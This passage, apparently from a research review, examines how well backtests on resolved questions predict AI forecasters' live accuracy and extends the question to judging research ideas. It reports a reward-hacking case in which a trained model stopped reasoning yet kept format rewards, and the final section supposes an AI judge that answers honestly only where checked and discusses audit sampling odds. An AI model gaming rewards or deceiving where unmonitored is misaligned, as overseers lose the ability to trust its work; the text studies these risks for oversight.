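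Differences in training details may partly explain the disagreement with the other studies. In the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, training also produced overconfident forecasts and garbled reasoning until the researchers changed the method and added penalties. The starting model matters too, because one that is badly calibrated before training, as Qwen3-32B was, can improve even with a noisy reward, while one already close to the right probabilities has more calibration to lose.

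For world events, a developer could reduce the noise by rewarding the model for matching the market price. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that this trades variance for bias. The price is much less noisy than the outcome, but a model trained to match it also learns the market's mistakes and isn't rewarded for disagreeing when the market is wrong.

Using the price to grade a model has a similar drawback. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, reports that a trained model with only 1.5 billion parameters made forecasts closer to market probabilities than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Under this measure, as under the similar one in Hindcast, a model gets no credit for disagreeing with the market and being right.

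## Do results on past questions carry over to open ones?

Developers train and test AI forecasters on resolved questions, but people want to use them on open ones. Even when no answers have leaked to the model, its backtest score can be a poor guide to its accuracy on open questions, because those may be of a different kind. Statisticians call this a distribution shift, meaning that the cases a model will face differ from the ones it was trained or tested on.

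Open questions about world events can cover different topics from past ones, look further ahead, or resolve yes more or less often. Patterns that held in the past can also stop holding.

### Topic and horizon

A test set's topics depend on where its questions come from. In a count that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,353 of 6,402 questions from ForecastBench, the live benchmark, concern security and defence. Of those, 3,220 come from a single database of armed conflict and follow one of two templates. Questions of the first type are about whether a country will have more events of some kind over 30 days than its recent average. Of the 914 questions from Polymarket, 468 are about sports. A system could do well on all of these conflict and sports questions and still be bad at judging whether a coalition government will last through the winter.

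Specialist work differs even more from the usual tests. According to *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), researchers have nearly always tested models on mixed sets of questions, without the data and tools that specialists use, and this may overstate how ready the models are for deployment.

The form of a question can affect accuracy as much as its topic. A conditional question asks how one event would change the chance of another, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the odds of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested AI forecasters on such questions around late 2025. They did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

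The second shift, in horizon, is built into backtesting because most questions that have already resolved are ones that resolve quickly. Testing only on these can hide differences between systems. FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort in its own agent software and in the model vendor's. The two versions tied on questions 30 days ahead, but at 60 days the vendor's version had a Brier score of 0.154 on yes/no questions, while FutureSearch's stayed at about 0.145 (p = 0.03). This is a single, marginally significant result that favours the software of the company that reported it, though it isn't surprising.

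There is almost no evidence either way for forecasts that look years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still have an edge on these, though Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* adds that competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

### Base rate

Suppose a forecaster has learned from questions of which 17% resolved yes, and now answers 17% to everything. On questions like those it scores 0.141. Then it moves to open questions of which 35% will resolve yes. Its score there is

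0.35 × (1 − 0.17)² + 0.65 × 0.17² = 0.260,

which is worse than always answering 50%.

The forecaster is responsible for only part of the drop. Even the best constant answer on the new questions, 35%, scores 0.228, so about 0.086 of the deterioration comes from the new questions being harder to predict. Only about 0.032, which is (0.35 − 0.17)², comes from the forecaster's outdated estimate of how often events happen.

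Shifts of this size do occur. About 17% of the resolved Polymarket markets that Hindcast started from had resolved yes. In Zhang and Stadie's twin experiment, the share of yes answers rose from about 18% before the imaginary cutoff to about 36% after it, on questions from the same benchmark. Correcting for the new share is easy once it is known, but nobody knows it until the questions resolve.

### When the world changes

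In the fourth kind of shift, the question and the evidence look the same as before, but the evidence now points to a different answer. From 1995 to 2021, the US Federal Reserve never raised interest rates by three quarters of a percentage point at one meeting. In 2022 it did so four times. A forecaster that gave such a rise almost no chance would have scored very well in a backtest on those 27 years.

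A language model's knowledge also goes out of date. On the Daily Oracle questions from Dai, Teehan and Ren, the models' performance fell over about four years by 21.5% on true/false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. These percentages are rough because the test was itself a backtest, its questions often revealed their answers, and memorised outcomes may have raised the scores on the oldest ones.

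The decline matters most to people who use the same model for a long time. Backtests of current models mostly use questions from the first few months after the training cutoff, when the model's background knowledge is most up to date. If a company runs the same model for a year, the model's forecasts will probably be less accurate than in the backtest.

### One past period is a small sample

Many of the outcomes in a thousand-question backtest may depend on the same few events, which makes the sample effectively smaller than it looks. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster works out the odds under each winner and averages them. If a reckless forecaster instead bases every answer on one candidate winning,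 and that candidate does win, it beats the honest forecaster across the whole test.

They also give a simpler version with coins. First, someone secretly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, every coin in the test will land heads two thirds of the time, and if it lands tails, only one third of the time. The honest forecast for each coin in the test is 1/2. Paleka and colleagues use the log score, but Brier scores give the same order:

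| Forecast for every coin | Secret flip was heads | Secret flip was tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The honest forecaster has the best average but is expected to come second whichever way the secret flip went. Adding more coins makes the reckless winner more certain to win, because all the coins share the same flip.

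Some people exploit this. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to structuring the answers to maximise the chance of winning. They don't know whether language models do anything similar, and doubt that current models are consistent enough to do so. Even if they don't, when a benchmark ranks fifty models with different biases, the top model is likely to be one whose bias happened to suit that period.

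Questions that share causes even slightly can provide much less information than the same number of independent questions. Suppose we compare two agents question by question, and the differences between their scores have a correlation of ρ = 0.05 from one question to another. Then n questions carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 300 questions that is about 19, and adding more questions from the same period can't raise it above 20. FutureSearch computes its confidence intervals by resampling individual questions, which treats them as independent. The questions in BTF-3 have as-of dates within a few weeks of each other, so those intervals may well be too narrow.

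A version of this problem is familiar in finance, where an agent that buys risky shares in a rising market will make money whether or not it can predict anything. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) cites a study of Chinese shares which found that most of what language-model agents earned came from exposure to the market and to particular styles of share. A backtest of a few months can't separate such gains from skill unless the tester subtracts the market's return.

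### Choosing the best of many backtests

Developers make the problem worse by testing many versions and keeping the one with the best score. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good prompts, and chance gives each one's score a standard deviation of about 0.005. The best-scoring prompt will, on average, look about 0.009 better than it is. That is nearly twice the lead of FutureSearch's own agent over Claude Opus 5 on BTF-3.

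*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to measure how often choosing a trading strategy by its past results leads to overfitting. The method splits the history into blocks, uses half of them to choose the best strategy, and ranks that strategy against the others on the other half. It repeats this for every way of dividing the blocks in half. The probability of overfitting is the share of divisions in which the chosen strategy falls below the median on the half not used to choose it. If the strategies don't differ in skill, this share is about 50%, however well the chosen strategy did on the first half. A forecasting team could run the same check on its prompts, though few seem to report doing so.

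Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, as Tashman recommended for time series in 2000. Each period needs its own as-of dates as well as its own resolution dates, so that any given election is still undecided in only one period. In the coin example, a forecaster that always says 2/3 has a 50% chance of beating the honest forecaster over a single period. Over five periods, each with its own secret flip, it would have to be lucky in at least four to have the better average, which has a 19% chance of happening.

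Dividing data into separate periods uses it up quickly, however. *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested a language model that ranks investment factors each month, over three 12-month windows. The average correlation between its rankings and the actual ones was 0.131. That would be useful if real, but a permutation test gave p = 0.11, and the researchers call the result underpowered. The newest models have only a few months of usable history to divide.

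### The same systems tested both ways

Very few researchers have compared the same system's results in a backtest and a live test. The clearest example is *FinForesight* (2026), a financial forecasting benchmark. It tests three models on three tasks, with three levels of protection against leaks. For each, it compares scores from a one-week backtest window, after the models' cutoffs, with scores from a one-week live window. The table shows how much higher the backtest score was on the event-forecasting task.

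| Model | Ordinary search | Search limited to the as-of date | Date limit plus a leakage filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.066 | 0.068 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.108 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.231 | 0.188 | 0.008 |

Across all nine comparisons, the filter reduced the average gap to 0.0285, 76% less than with ordinary search. The remaining gap was smallest on the event task and must have averaged about 0.039 on the other two.

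This suggests that leakage caused most of the original gap and that a distribution shift caused little of it. But a filter can also close the gap by removing articles that people could legitimately have read at the time. That lowers the backtest score, which could offset the effect of some leaks that got through. The windows were also only a week long, which gave the world little time to change, so the result is encouraging for short forecasts but is little evidence about long ones.

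A second comparison comes from *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), which tested a system in four weekly rounds of the live benchmark FutureX in April and May 2026 and backtested it on past FutureX questions. The paper reports that the backtest scores were consistent with the live ones, so the backtest "closely mirrors actual forecasting capability". However, the live scores in that comparison come from one week in May, and the paper also notes that FutureX results vary visibly from week to week. Wang and colleagues point out that the system's filter reads each question together with its known answer, so the evidence that reaches the agent can depend on the outcome.

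FutureSearch says it also checked this on Bench to the Future and found that backtest rankings track live ones. The company has a stake in the benchmark, so an independent check would be stronger evidence. Still, correct rankings are easier for a backtest to produce than accurate scores, and they are what a developer needs when choosing between two versions.

### Claims of parity with top forecasters

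The boldest claims about AI forecasters have come from backtests. In *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* (2024), Phan, Khoja and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety reported a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd.

That lead depends on Platt scaling, which adjusts a forecaster's probabilities using a curve fitted to outcomes. Without it the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, and the researchers didn't apply the correction to the crowd's forecasts. The lead is also much smaller than the margin of error, which is about 0.027 for a comparison on 177 questions, or 15 times the lead, judging by the noise between two leading agents on BTF-2. Danny Halawi, who led the 2024 forecasting study discussed earlier, tried the system on different questions and reported informally that the result didn't replicate. Leakage from misdated articles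 may also have contributed to the lead.

*AIA Forecaster* compares its system with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in past forecasting tournaments, on ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved. The system's headline score was slightly better than the median superforecaster's (0.108 to 0.111, where lower is better), but its score was slightly worse on a separate set containing only market questions (0.0753 to 0.0740). *AIA Forecaster* therefore claims only that the two are statistically indistinguishable, and adds that ForecastBench is fairly easy. On the harder MarketLiquid set, the system scored 0.1258 and did worse than the market, although a mix of the system's and the market's forecasts beat either alone.

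The same team ran a live test on 64 markets in August 2025 and scored 0.1002. The questions were different from those in the backtests and may have been easier, so the score doesn't show that the system does better live. The team says that 64 markets are too few to separate its system from the market. By the BTF-2 yardstick, the margin of error would be about 0.045. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* describes an even smaller live test, on 31 questions, which found no statistical difference between a crowd of 12 models and a human crowd, though a test that small was unlikely to find one.

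### Metaculus's live tournaments

Metaculus has run the longest series of live comparisons between AI forecasters and experts. Each season, a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters hand-picked by Metaculus answer the same questions. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. On a yes/no question, the head-to-head score is the bots' log score minus the professionals' log score, multiplied by 100. A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, for example 61% when the bots gave it 50%.

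| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In May 2026, Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) reported, from a synthesis of 11 of its own analyses, that professionals had beaten bots in every comparison to date. Metaculus doesn't accept the backtests as proof that any bot equals a superforecaster. It has a stake in that argument because it runs and advertises the live tournaments. Its press release for the benchmark (Metaculus, 2026) lists the advantages of live questions over existing tests. However, it publishes its data and code, and its latest results favour the bots.

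The spring comparison covered 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. According to Metaculus, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the professionals' summer lead at 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. That implies a margin of error of about six points, so either team could be the better one. The professionals still have an edge as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in spring, and four of them did in summer.

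Both backtests claimed parity with human forecasters before Metaculus's live comparisons showed anything like it. Phan and colleagues made the claim more than a year earlier, and the AIA team a few months earlier. The gap looks like evidence that backtests overstate a system's skill, which leakage or lucky samples could easily explain, but the opponents also differed. Phan and colleagues compared their system with an ordinary crowd, and the AIA team compared theirs with individual superforecasters, while the Metaculus bots faced a team of professionals. Neither backtested system is known to have been on the bot team. A system could match the median superforecaster and still lose to the combined forecasts of Metaculus's ten professionals.

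Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup of about fifty questions, open to anyone, human or AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in spring 2026 people took the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. On 5 September 2026, Jeffrey Liang's bot laertes became the first AI to win a seasonal Cup. Mantic came second and FutureSearch fifth, with people in third and fourth.

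Mantic and FutureSearch both develop their systems by testing them on historical data, and their results show that teams who rely on backtests can build forecasters that work on open questions. Foresight-32B, which the company Lightning Rod trained with the method of *Future-as-Label*, also reached first place in the sports section of Prophet Arena, a live benchmark. It is less clear whether backtesting made these systems good. Liang estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot that beat them, and many bot makers who don't backtest have also stayed competitive.

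Rankings also vary a lot. Mantic was fourth among the bots in Metaculus's spring tournament, but 19th in the table that included the professionals. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a summer Cup leaderboard from 20 August, in which a bot called cassi was fourth and Mantic was fifth. Just over two weeks later Mantic was second, and cassi finished outside the top five.

Over fifty questions, a few results can decide the order, as one of Mantic's successes shows. Early in the Cup, Mantic gave Abelardo De La Espriella a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, when the consensus was about 30%, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). He won, so Mantic's forecast had a Brier score of 0.36 and the consensus 0.49. If he had lost, the same forecasts would have scored 0.16 and 0.09, and Mantic would have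 fallen behind on that question. The Hindustan Times article also notes that the Cup's entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that its four-month horizon doesn't test forecasts over years.

### ForecastBench and the market price

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions. Tests of the hypothesis that a system is only as accurate as superforecasters gave p = 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These tests didn't find a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none.

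The human forecasts in the comparison are also two years old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that superforecasters last answered questions in 2024. The institute has since estimated how they would have done, but acknowledges that the estimate gets less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

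Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has other objections besides the old baseline. In 2024 the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas they normally work in teams, which randomised trials have found to be more accurate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also points out that some "market questions", such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are easy to look up in a database. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but the institute's own caveats support the company's point about the baseline.

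Early leads on ForecastBench have faded before. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which scores only the quickly resolving dataset questions. By April only one did, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, says its own analysis shows that the early rankings are robust. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, so the models have clearly improved on quickly resolving dataset questions.

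The market questions raise a harder problem, because entrants can see the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done better than the price they were given. Among those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 had done worse and, after a correction for multiple tests, none had done better. A version of Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest.

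So when the two do equally well on these questions, it mostly means that both stay close to a good market price. That is weak evidence about questions with no market, where people most need a forecaster.

### How to measure the gap

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of using resolved questions, because the systems, the questions or the human opponents changed at the same time. A proper study would run the same systems both ways on matched questions:

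1. Researchers fix several forecasting systems, including the exact model versions, and record their forecasts on open questions. They also save the pages that the systems could search.
2. When the questions have resolved, they run the same systems on the same questions as a backtest, with the original forecast dates as the as-of dates. They do this once with the saved pages and once with a date-filtered live search.
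3. They also backtest the systems on older resolved questions from after the models' training cutoffs. Each older question is matched to one of the live questions by topic, horizon and market price at the time of the forecast.
4. They repeat the whole exercise in several seasons, so that a single election or war can't decide the result.

The second step keeps the questions the same, so any consistent gap between the live and backtest scores must come from how the backtest recreates the past, through leaks or missing pages. The third step uses different questions of the same type. If the systems do worse live than on the older questions, even with the saved pages and no sign of leaks, either the world has changed or the models' knowledge has become outdated.

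Developers would benefit most from knowing how well the difference between two systems' backtest scores predicts the difference between their scores on open questions. A developer can still choose the best system if a backtest improves every score by 0.02, but may choose the wrong one if it improves some scores more than others. For example, a system that searches more thoroughly would find more leaked information about the outcomes.

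At the noise level of BTF-2, the study would need about 1,300 questions to measure the difference between two leading agents to within 0.01. Metaculus scored 297 questions in its spring bot tournament, so collecting enough at that rate would take more than four seasons. ForecastBench generates questions much faster, and *ForecastBench* (2024) describes public datasets of its questions, their outcomes, and forecasts by superforecasters and the general public. Researchers could start with those datasets and any entrant whose exact model version is still available, but they would still have to start saving the web pages now.

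## Can resolved cases supervise judgments other than event forecasts?

A researcher with ten ideas for improving a language model and the budget to test two has to guess which will work. Only an experiment can show whether the guess was right, and it may take weeks. Since these guesses eventually resolve, as election forecasts do, a developer can collect ideas that someone has already tried, hide the results, and train or test a model on predicting which ones worked.

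### BrainBench and a harder successor

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built an early test of this kind, BrainBench, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took 200 recent journal abstracts and made a second version of each with different results but the same background and methods. The task was to pick the original. The researchers counted a model as choosing whichever version's text it assigned the higher probability, rather than asking it for a written answer. Language models averaged 81.4%, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%.

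They found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models also did much worse when given only the altered sentences, so they must have used the background and methods. But spotting a rewritten abstract is easier than predicting a result from scratch, since the rewriting may leave traces. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench. This suggests that a model can score well without reasoning about experiments as a scientist would. It doesn't make the scores meaningless, because patterns that link methods to results would survive reversal.

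For *SciPredict* (2026), Sehwag, Lau and colleagues wrote 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Only 40% are multiple choice, and the rest need a written answer or a number within a set range. Models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are no longer the latest, got 14% to 26% right, and experts got about 20%. We can't compare these scores with BrainBench's, where guessing gets 50%.

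The experts were much better than the models at judging which questions they could answer correctly. They correctly answered about 5% of the questions they rated impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of those they rated most predictable. The models correctly answered about 20%, regardless of how predictable they rated the question.

### Choosing between two research ideas

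Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, consider BrainBench too easy, noting that even a small fine-tuned model scores more than 80% on it. In their own test, a model reads summaries of two methods from the same AI paper, without the results, and predicts which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Because the methods come from the same paper, they were tested under the same conditions.

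They split the pairs by date. The 6,000 training pairs come from before 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends, and each of the 1,585 test pairs includes at least one method published after that date. The model could search for papers, but only older ones. Fine-tuning on the training pairs raised its accuracy from 51.9% to 77%. The same training raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%, which suggests that the pairs don't contain an obvious clue to the answer.

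The test shows the model each pair of ideas in both orders and counts an answer as correct only if the model picks the right idea both times. Guessing separately for each order scores 25% on average, while guessing once and keeping the same idea scores 50%. Wen and colleagues say that untrained models do no better than random guessing, but a model that scores 52% under this rule has probably picked the right idea more than 52% of the time and lost points for inconsistency.

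They also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs on language-model topics, with five experts per pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the fine-tuned system on 29 (64.4%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting only the expert who did best on each topic raises the human score to 27 pairs (60.0%), but this favours the experts because they were chosen using the same answers. The results show that the task is hard for people, but they don't establish that the system is better than a good researcher.

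### A judge that stopped giving reasons

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) wanted a small model that could explain its choices. They built 11,488 pairs from PapersWithCode, a website that recorded benchmark results, and trained Qwen3-8B in several ways, the simplest of which used only the right answers.

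The researchers used reinforcement learning to get explanations. The model gained three points for a right answer, lost three for a wrong one, and could gain or lose up to one more for its format, which included a marked section for reasoning. Partway through training, the model stopped writing reasoning but still received the format points. When they penalised responses under 600 characters, it repeated the same three or four sentences before answering.

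This is reward hacking, earning the reward without doing what the designer wanted. The researchers prevented this form of it by first fine-tuning the model on examples of reasoning, including 170 pairs for which the original papers explained why one method won. Accuracy was only 37.5% after that stage, but reinforcement learning raised it to 71.4%, and the reasoning stayed coherent. With a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, Dr. GRPO, the model reached the same accuracy, but its reasoning became shorter. The model sometimes justified a choice by calling one idea "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates.

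The table shows accuracy on three tests, all with the both-orders rule.

| Model | Main test | Later papers, other fields | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Trained on answers alone | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |
| Reasoning examples, then reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
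| The same with Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 61.1% | 46.0% | Not reported |

Mule and colleagues grouped the ideas by year and put about a fifth of each group in the main test, rather than splitting by time, so the model trained on ideas from the same years as the test ideas and from later years. No idea is in both sets, but the training set can include ideas closely related to those in the test. Later results can also reveal trends that help the model judge earlier pairs, as in Mantic's training set.

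The second test uses 705 pairs from 2024 onwards, in fields other than language processing. The model trained on answers alone fell by 31 points and GPT-5 by 15, which erased the smaller model's 16-point lead. The test is harder for both, partly because it includes near-ties. The field and the date changed together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Qwen3 has no official cutoff, so its training data may also include some of these papers.

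On Wen and colleagues' pairs, the best small model scored 67.5%. Mule and colleagues compare this with the 51.4% that GPT-4.1 scored before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 77%.

### Time-split tests in drug discovery

Drug researchers faced this problem long before language models. They train models to predict from a compound's structure whether it will act on a target in the body, and a laboratory measurement later shows whether it does. They usually tested these models on a randomly chosen share of the compounds, held out from training. But chemists work in series, changing a molecule slightly each time, so a random split leaves near-copies of the test compounds in the training set.

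In 2013, Sheridan compared random splits with time splits, which train on compounds measured before some date and test on later ones. *Retrospective assessment of rat liver microsomal stability at NCATS* reports that on large data sets from the drug company Merck, the time-split results were closer to how the models did on new compounds, while random splits were too optimistic. Sheridan also warned that holding out whole chemical families can make a test harder than chemists' real work.

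A misleading test can also lead people to choose the wrong model. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* describes the "Kubinyi paradox", an early observation that the models with the best cross-validation scores did worst on new compounds.

*Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation* (Almendra and Falcao, 2026) measured the difference on 14 public data sets, using a correlation score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance.

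| Test compounds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random fifth | 0.72 |
| Random fifth, without close relatives of training compounds | 0.48 |
| Compounds from later years | 0.19 |
| Later years, without close relatives | 0.15 |

Cross-validation within the older data gave 0.73, so a developer would have expected about the same on the newer data, but the result was 0.19. Removing close relatives from the random test explains less than half of the gap between 0.72 and 0.19. The rest probably reflects changes over time in what chemists make and measure. None of the four learning algorithms consistently avoided the drop. The drop may be smaller inside one company, because public data combine the work of many laboratories with different projects.

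### What does a new kind of judgment need?

The method can extend to another kind of judgment if its cases resolve, the tester can recover the evidence people had beforehand, the recorded outcome measures what the user wants, and old cases resemble new ones.

Small machine-learning experiments resolve quickly. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose changes to programs for eight old Kaggle competitions, then ran each change for up to 15 minutes. Larger projects can take a researcher more than 100 hours. But an idea resolves only if someone tries it, so archives contain the ideas that researchers thought worth testing and the compounds that chemists thought worth making. An AI judge that screens hundreds of machine-written ideas will see many that no one would have tried, and there are no past outcomes for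 ideas like those.

The evidence available before a result was known can be hard to reconstruct. In the studies based on papers, a language model wrote each description from the finished paper. The description left out the results, but by then the researchers had adjusted the method until it worked and knew which details mattered. A researcher choosing between two rough plans has less information. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem because their models wrote the ideas before anyone tested them. Court cases like those used to test TimeSPEC are also good candidates, because the filings are dated.

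Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, give a model the papers on a topic up to some date and check whether its proposed ideas appear in later papers. This outcome can measure the wrong thing, because a popular idea needn't be a good one and a vague proposal matches more papers than a precise one. Qwen2.5 scored above GPT-4.1 but also made broader proposals, and the researchers couldn't determine how much the breadth helped.

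The problem can be subtler when an AI agent produced the records. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 pairs of programs from an agent's old runs and labelled as better the program in each pair that led to the higher score after further revisions. But the agent had spent more time revising programs that scored well early on, so a program with a lower early score might have ended up ahead if it had been revised as much. The researchers acknowledge that their labels inherit this bias.

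Old cases can also mislead when they look similar to a new one but differ in some important way. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, give an example with Muon, an algorithm for training neural networks. Variants of Muon had mostly helped in other training setups, so a simple method that averages the most similar past cases predicted that one variant would bring a gain of 0.018 in a setup called Nanochat. It brought a drop of 0.036 instead, because Nanochat already used Muon. Claude Opus 5, which was given no past records, predicted a drop of 0.035.

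But past records usually helped the language model. With records from the same setup, the correlation between its ranking of new experiments and the actual ranking rose from 0.51 to 0.77 on average. With records only from other setups, it rose from 0.63 to 0.73 on a different group of tests.

### Published successes and familiar ideas

Most papers that introduce a method report that it beat older ones, so a judge trained on papers may overestimate how often new ideas work. Real success rates are lower than in published papers and vary a lot. When Bansal and colleagues asked models for changes that would improve a score, 88% of the changes Claude Fable 5.1 proposed did so, compared with 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 52% for Kimi K3.

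Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, including failed ones. It was right on 63.6% of them, well below its 77% on published work. Publication could explain the gap, but the system did no better than 63.6% on the 45 published pairs that the experts judged. With only 33 unpublished pairs, coin flips would also do at least as well about one time in twelve.

Other studies suggest that a model can predict results that no journal has selected for publication. Bansal and colleagues tested models on 269 ideas with no publication filter. Claude Opus 5.5, without special training, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of them. Always predicting a fall would have been right a little under 60% of the time, since the researchers had asked for harmful changes in half the cases. The models may have learned what works from public discussion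 of the old competitions, and they underestimated large effects. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 preregistered survey experiments in social science. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects, and accuracy stayed high on unpublished studies.

Developers can also put failures in the training data. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a machine-learning program will output. Its training data includes failed runs because, the paper reports, a predictor trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where an agent most needs a warning.

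There is less evidence that trained judges favour familiar ideas, and some results suggest the opposite. Nearly all of Mule and colleagues' trained models leaned towards newer ideas on the easiest pairs. Wen and colleagues' model favoured older ideas when it read only the abstracts of related papers, but giving it summaries of the full papers reduced this preference. The final system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. It did rely somewhat on other features, such as how specialised an idea was. It got 81% of pairs right when the more specialised idea had won and 62% otherwise.

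None of these tests covers an idea unlike anything in the literature, because reviewers had already accepted nearly all the test ideas. The drug results show that models can be much less accurate on unfamiliar cases, which is a different problem from being biased against them.

### Overseeing work that people can't check

AI agents can now propose more experiments than people have time to read or run. A judge that has done well on resolved cases can help choose among them. Foster and colleagues developed such a judge using old runs on image, video and audio tasks, then used it to choose experiments for an agent working on 20 text and data tasks. With the same 24 hours of computing, the agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the judge could run small pilot experiments first. The average was 0.748 when every candidate was run and the best kept at each step, without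 counting the extra computing time.

A good record can't show that a judge is honest. A judge trying to get a certain project approved could answer accurately wherever it expected to be checked, mislead people elsewhere, and score as well as an honest judge. As far as anyone knows, the model that stopped reasoning had no such plan, but it shows that we can learn little from right answers about how a judge reached them. It was 73% accurate, slightly more accurate than the version with coherent explanations.

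Bansal and colleagues tested whether models are more optimistic about their own ideas, which is one narrow kind of bias. The average difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.08. But the prompts didn't say who had written each idea, and nothing rewarded the models for favouring their own.

A good record also doesn't establish skill on a different kind of case. This matters most for the judgments that people are least able to make themselves. For example, nobody has resolved cases about whether a safety measure will hold against systems far more capable than today's, and a judge's record on small training experiments could be as poor a guide to that question as the 0.73 was to the later compounds.

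People may still be able to tell when to distrust a judge. In Sehwag and colleagues' test, the models were more accurate on questions that human experts had rated as predictable, but the models' own ratings did not predict their accuracy. An overseer could accept the judge's answers on the questions experts rate as predictable and require an experiment on the others.

A laboratory could also run a random sample of the ideas that its judge rejects. This would supply outcomes that archives lack, and the judge couldn't predict which rejections the laboratory would test. If the laboratory samples a tenth of them, though, a judge that deliberately rejects one good idea still has a 90% chance of avoiding detection. Sampling also can't help with judgments that no experiment will settle in time.
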